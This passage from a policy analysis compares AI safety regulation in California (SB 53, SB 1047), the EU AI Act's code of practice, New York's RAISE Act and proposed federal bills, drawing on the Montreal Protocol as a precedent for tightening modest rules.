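Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required. This is roughly what we would expect, since a company that faces fines for breaking its framework has good reason to keep its most ambitious promises in another document.

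Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months later, but SB 53 probably did not cause this. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change seven months before Newsom signed the law. And if the compliance framework was the only binding document, the promise was never a legal duty.

However, a court may not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. The law also forbids materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages such risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

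The evidence for the side effect is therefore suggestive but limited. Other leading developers have also weakened their promises to pause, but competition explains that at least as well. The side effect also depends on companies expecting enforcement, and they have seen little of it under SB 53.

SB 1047 would have reduced the incentive to promise less, because a company that promised very little would have been easier to sue. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of comparable developers.

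Candour can hurt a company in the same way. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop Musk's AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The groups took these remarks from interviews and financial filings, but a lawyer could just as easily use the honest risk reports that transparency laws depend on against the companies that wrote them.

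### Europe's stricter duty

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply.

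Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess it. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must leave a safety margin and justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office. These requirements are much closer to those of SB 1047 than to those of SB 53.

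| Company | SB 1047 | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Signed all of it |
| Google | Opposed | Signed all of it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed all of it |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Its owner, Musk, supported the bill | Signed only the safety chapter |

Google and OpenAI accepted a duty in Europe similar to the one they had fought in California, probably in large part because binding law stands behind the European code. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance another way, which is harder. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. Mistral signed the whole code, although it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

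xAI's choice is also informative. If companies simply avoided the most demanding safety rules, it should have rejected the safety chapter. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright instead. The latter concerns material that companies use to train their models, so for some developers it may be a bigger burden than a safety duty whose criteria they write themselves.

That freedom also makes the European result less impressive. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a risk was unreasonable and award damages. Under the code, a company can in principle satisfy the rule by setting a lenient standard, unless the AI Office objects. So companies accepted a stricter duty backed by binding law, but they could partly define that duty themselves.

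On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $300 million, equal to the maximum penalty for 300 violations of SB 53.

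Four months is too short a time to tell whether companies will obey. The Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after it began investigating them under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The signatures show that companies accept the rule. Better evidence of obedience would be a company holding back a model because it failed the company's own criteria, or a regulator rejecting a company's criteria as too lax.

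### How the ozone treaty became stricter

People who support modest laws often hope that these laws will grow stricter, and the best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, though scientists already doubted that this was enough.

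In 1990 the members agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Production of the chemicals has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The treaty's design made it easier to tighten. Expert panels reviewed the evidence regularly, and a two-thirds majority could speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covered. Those changes bound every member, including those that voted against them. Adding new chemicals still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

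Trade measures made staying out of the treaty expensive. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and later restricted exports and some products. As more countries joined, outsiders lost access to more of the world market. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers the threat of trade restrictions central to the treaty's success. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

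Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, examined cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Montreal Protocol's limits required them. The pattern fitted countries acting in their own interest, and they concluded that the treaty may largely have written down what governments were already prepared to do. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its officials calculated that further cuts would benefit the country even if it acted alone.

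This selection effect explains what came later less well. A complete phase-out went far beyond the cuts of the 1980s, and poorer countries had much less reason to make it on their own. The modest start therefore seems to have helped more by creating a procedure for further reductions than by reducing emissions itself.

The phase-out of CFCs would be harder to repeat with AI. The big chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so a ban created a market for them, but an AI developer that gives up a dangerous model has no similar replacement to sell. The United States may also have gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, in which case it was not in the prisoner's dilemma that AI developers may face.

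SB 53 also lacks the treaty's procedure. Every year from 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make those changes, and the department's task does not include proposing stricter duties. The European law is closer to the treaty because it makes access to a large market depend on compliance.

### Does a weak law block a strong one?

Critics of modest laws fear the opposite of the Montreal story. Once politicians have passed something called an AI safety law, they can say they have dealt with the problem.

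New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence for this worry. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, California had a weaker law, and she insisted on changes that brought New York's close to it. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law still kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

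Newsom had encouraged this kind of copying by presenting his law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Without a Californian model to point to, Hochul might have weakened the bill or vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* describes heavy resistance to broad state AI laws from technology companies and other businesses, and that resistance would have existed even without SB 53.

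Some supporters of modest laws, however, now want strict ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law because it did not yet know which rules would target the real risks. Transparency was supposed to provide the evidence. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear, and he proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

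Defenders of modest rules predicted this sequence, but the modest laws may not have caused it. Amodei credits the abilities of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, not anything companies disclosed under SB 53. The Hugging Face attack did not come to light through SB 53 either; OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still pass a stricter one.

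| Proposal | What distinguishes it | How far it goes beyond current practice |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Some companies already let the government test models, but by agreement |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Developers now decide for themselves when a model is ready, unless the government intervenes |
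| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators, but no company has accepted a speed limit |

All three proposals go further than SB 53, which suggests that this modest law did not satisfy the demand for regulation. But proposing a bill is easy, and only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents is right, even the most ambitious proposal could take effect too late.

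### When the government did not ask

The strictest rule that any leading American developer has obeyed came from export controls, not a safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used those controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials early access to top models, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

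Four months after deciding that it could not promise to pause alone, Anthropic took its best models off the market when the government ordered it to. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies in a race will not obey strict rules. It fits the pattern in treaties, where more demanding commitments need stronger enforcement, since the order was burdensome and the government could enforce it. A developer in China would not have had this reason to comply.

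It is much less clear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. It lasted 19 days, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, developers do not know what to fix before a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating companies equally. The Defense Department had already punished Anthropic that year for refusing some military uses of its models, so there is reason to ask whether safety was the only motive. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block models to four risks and add protections against political favouritism.
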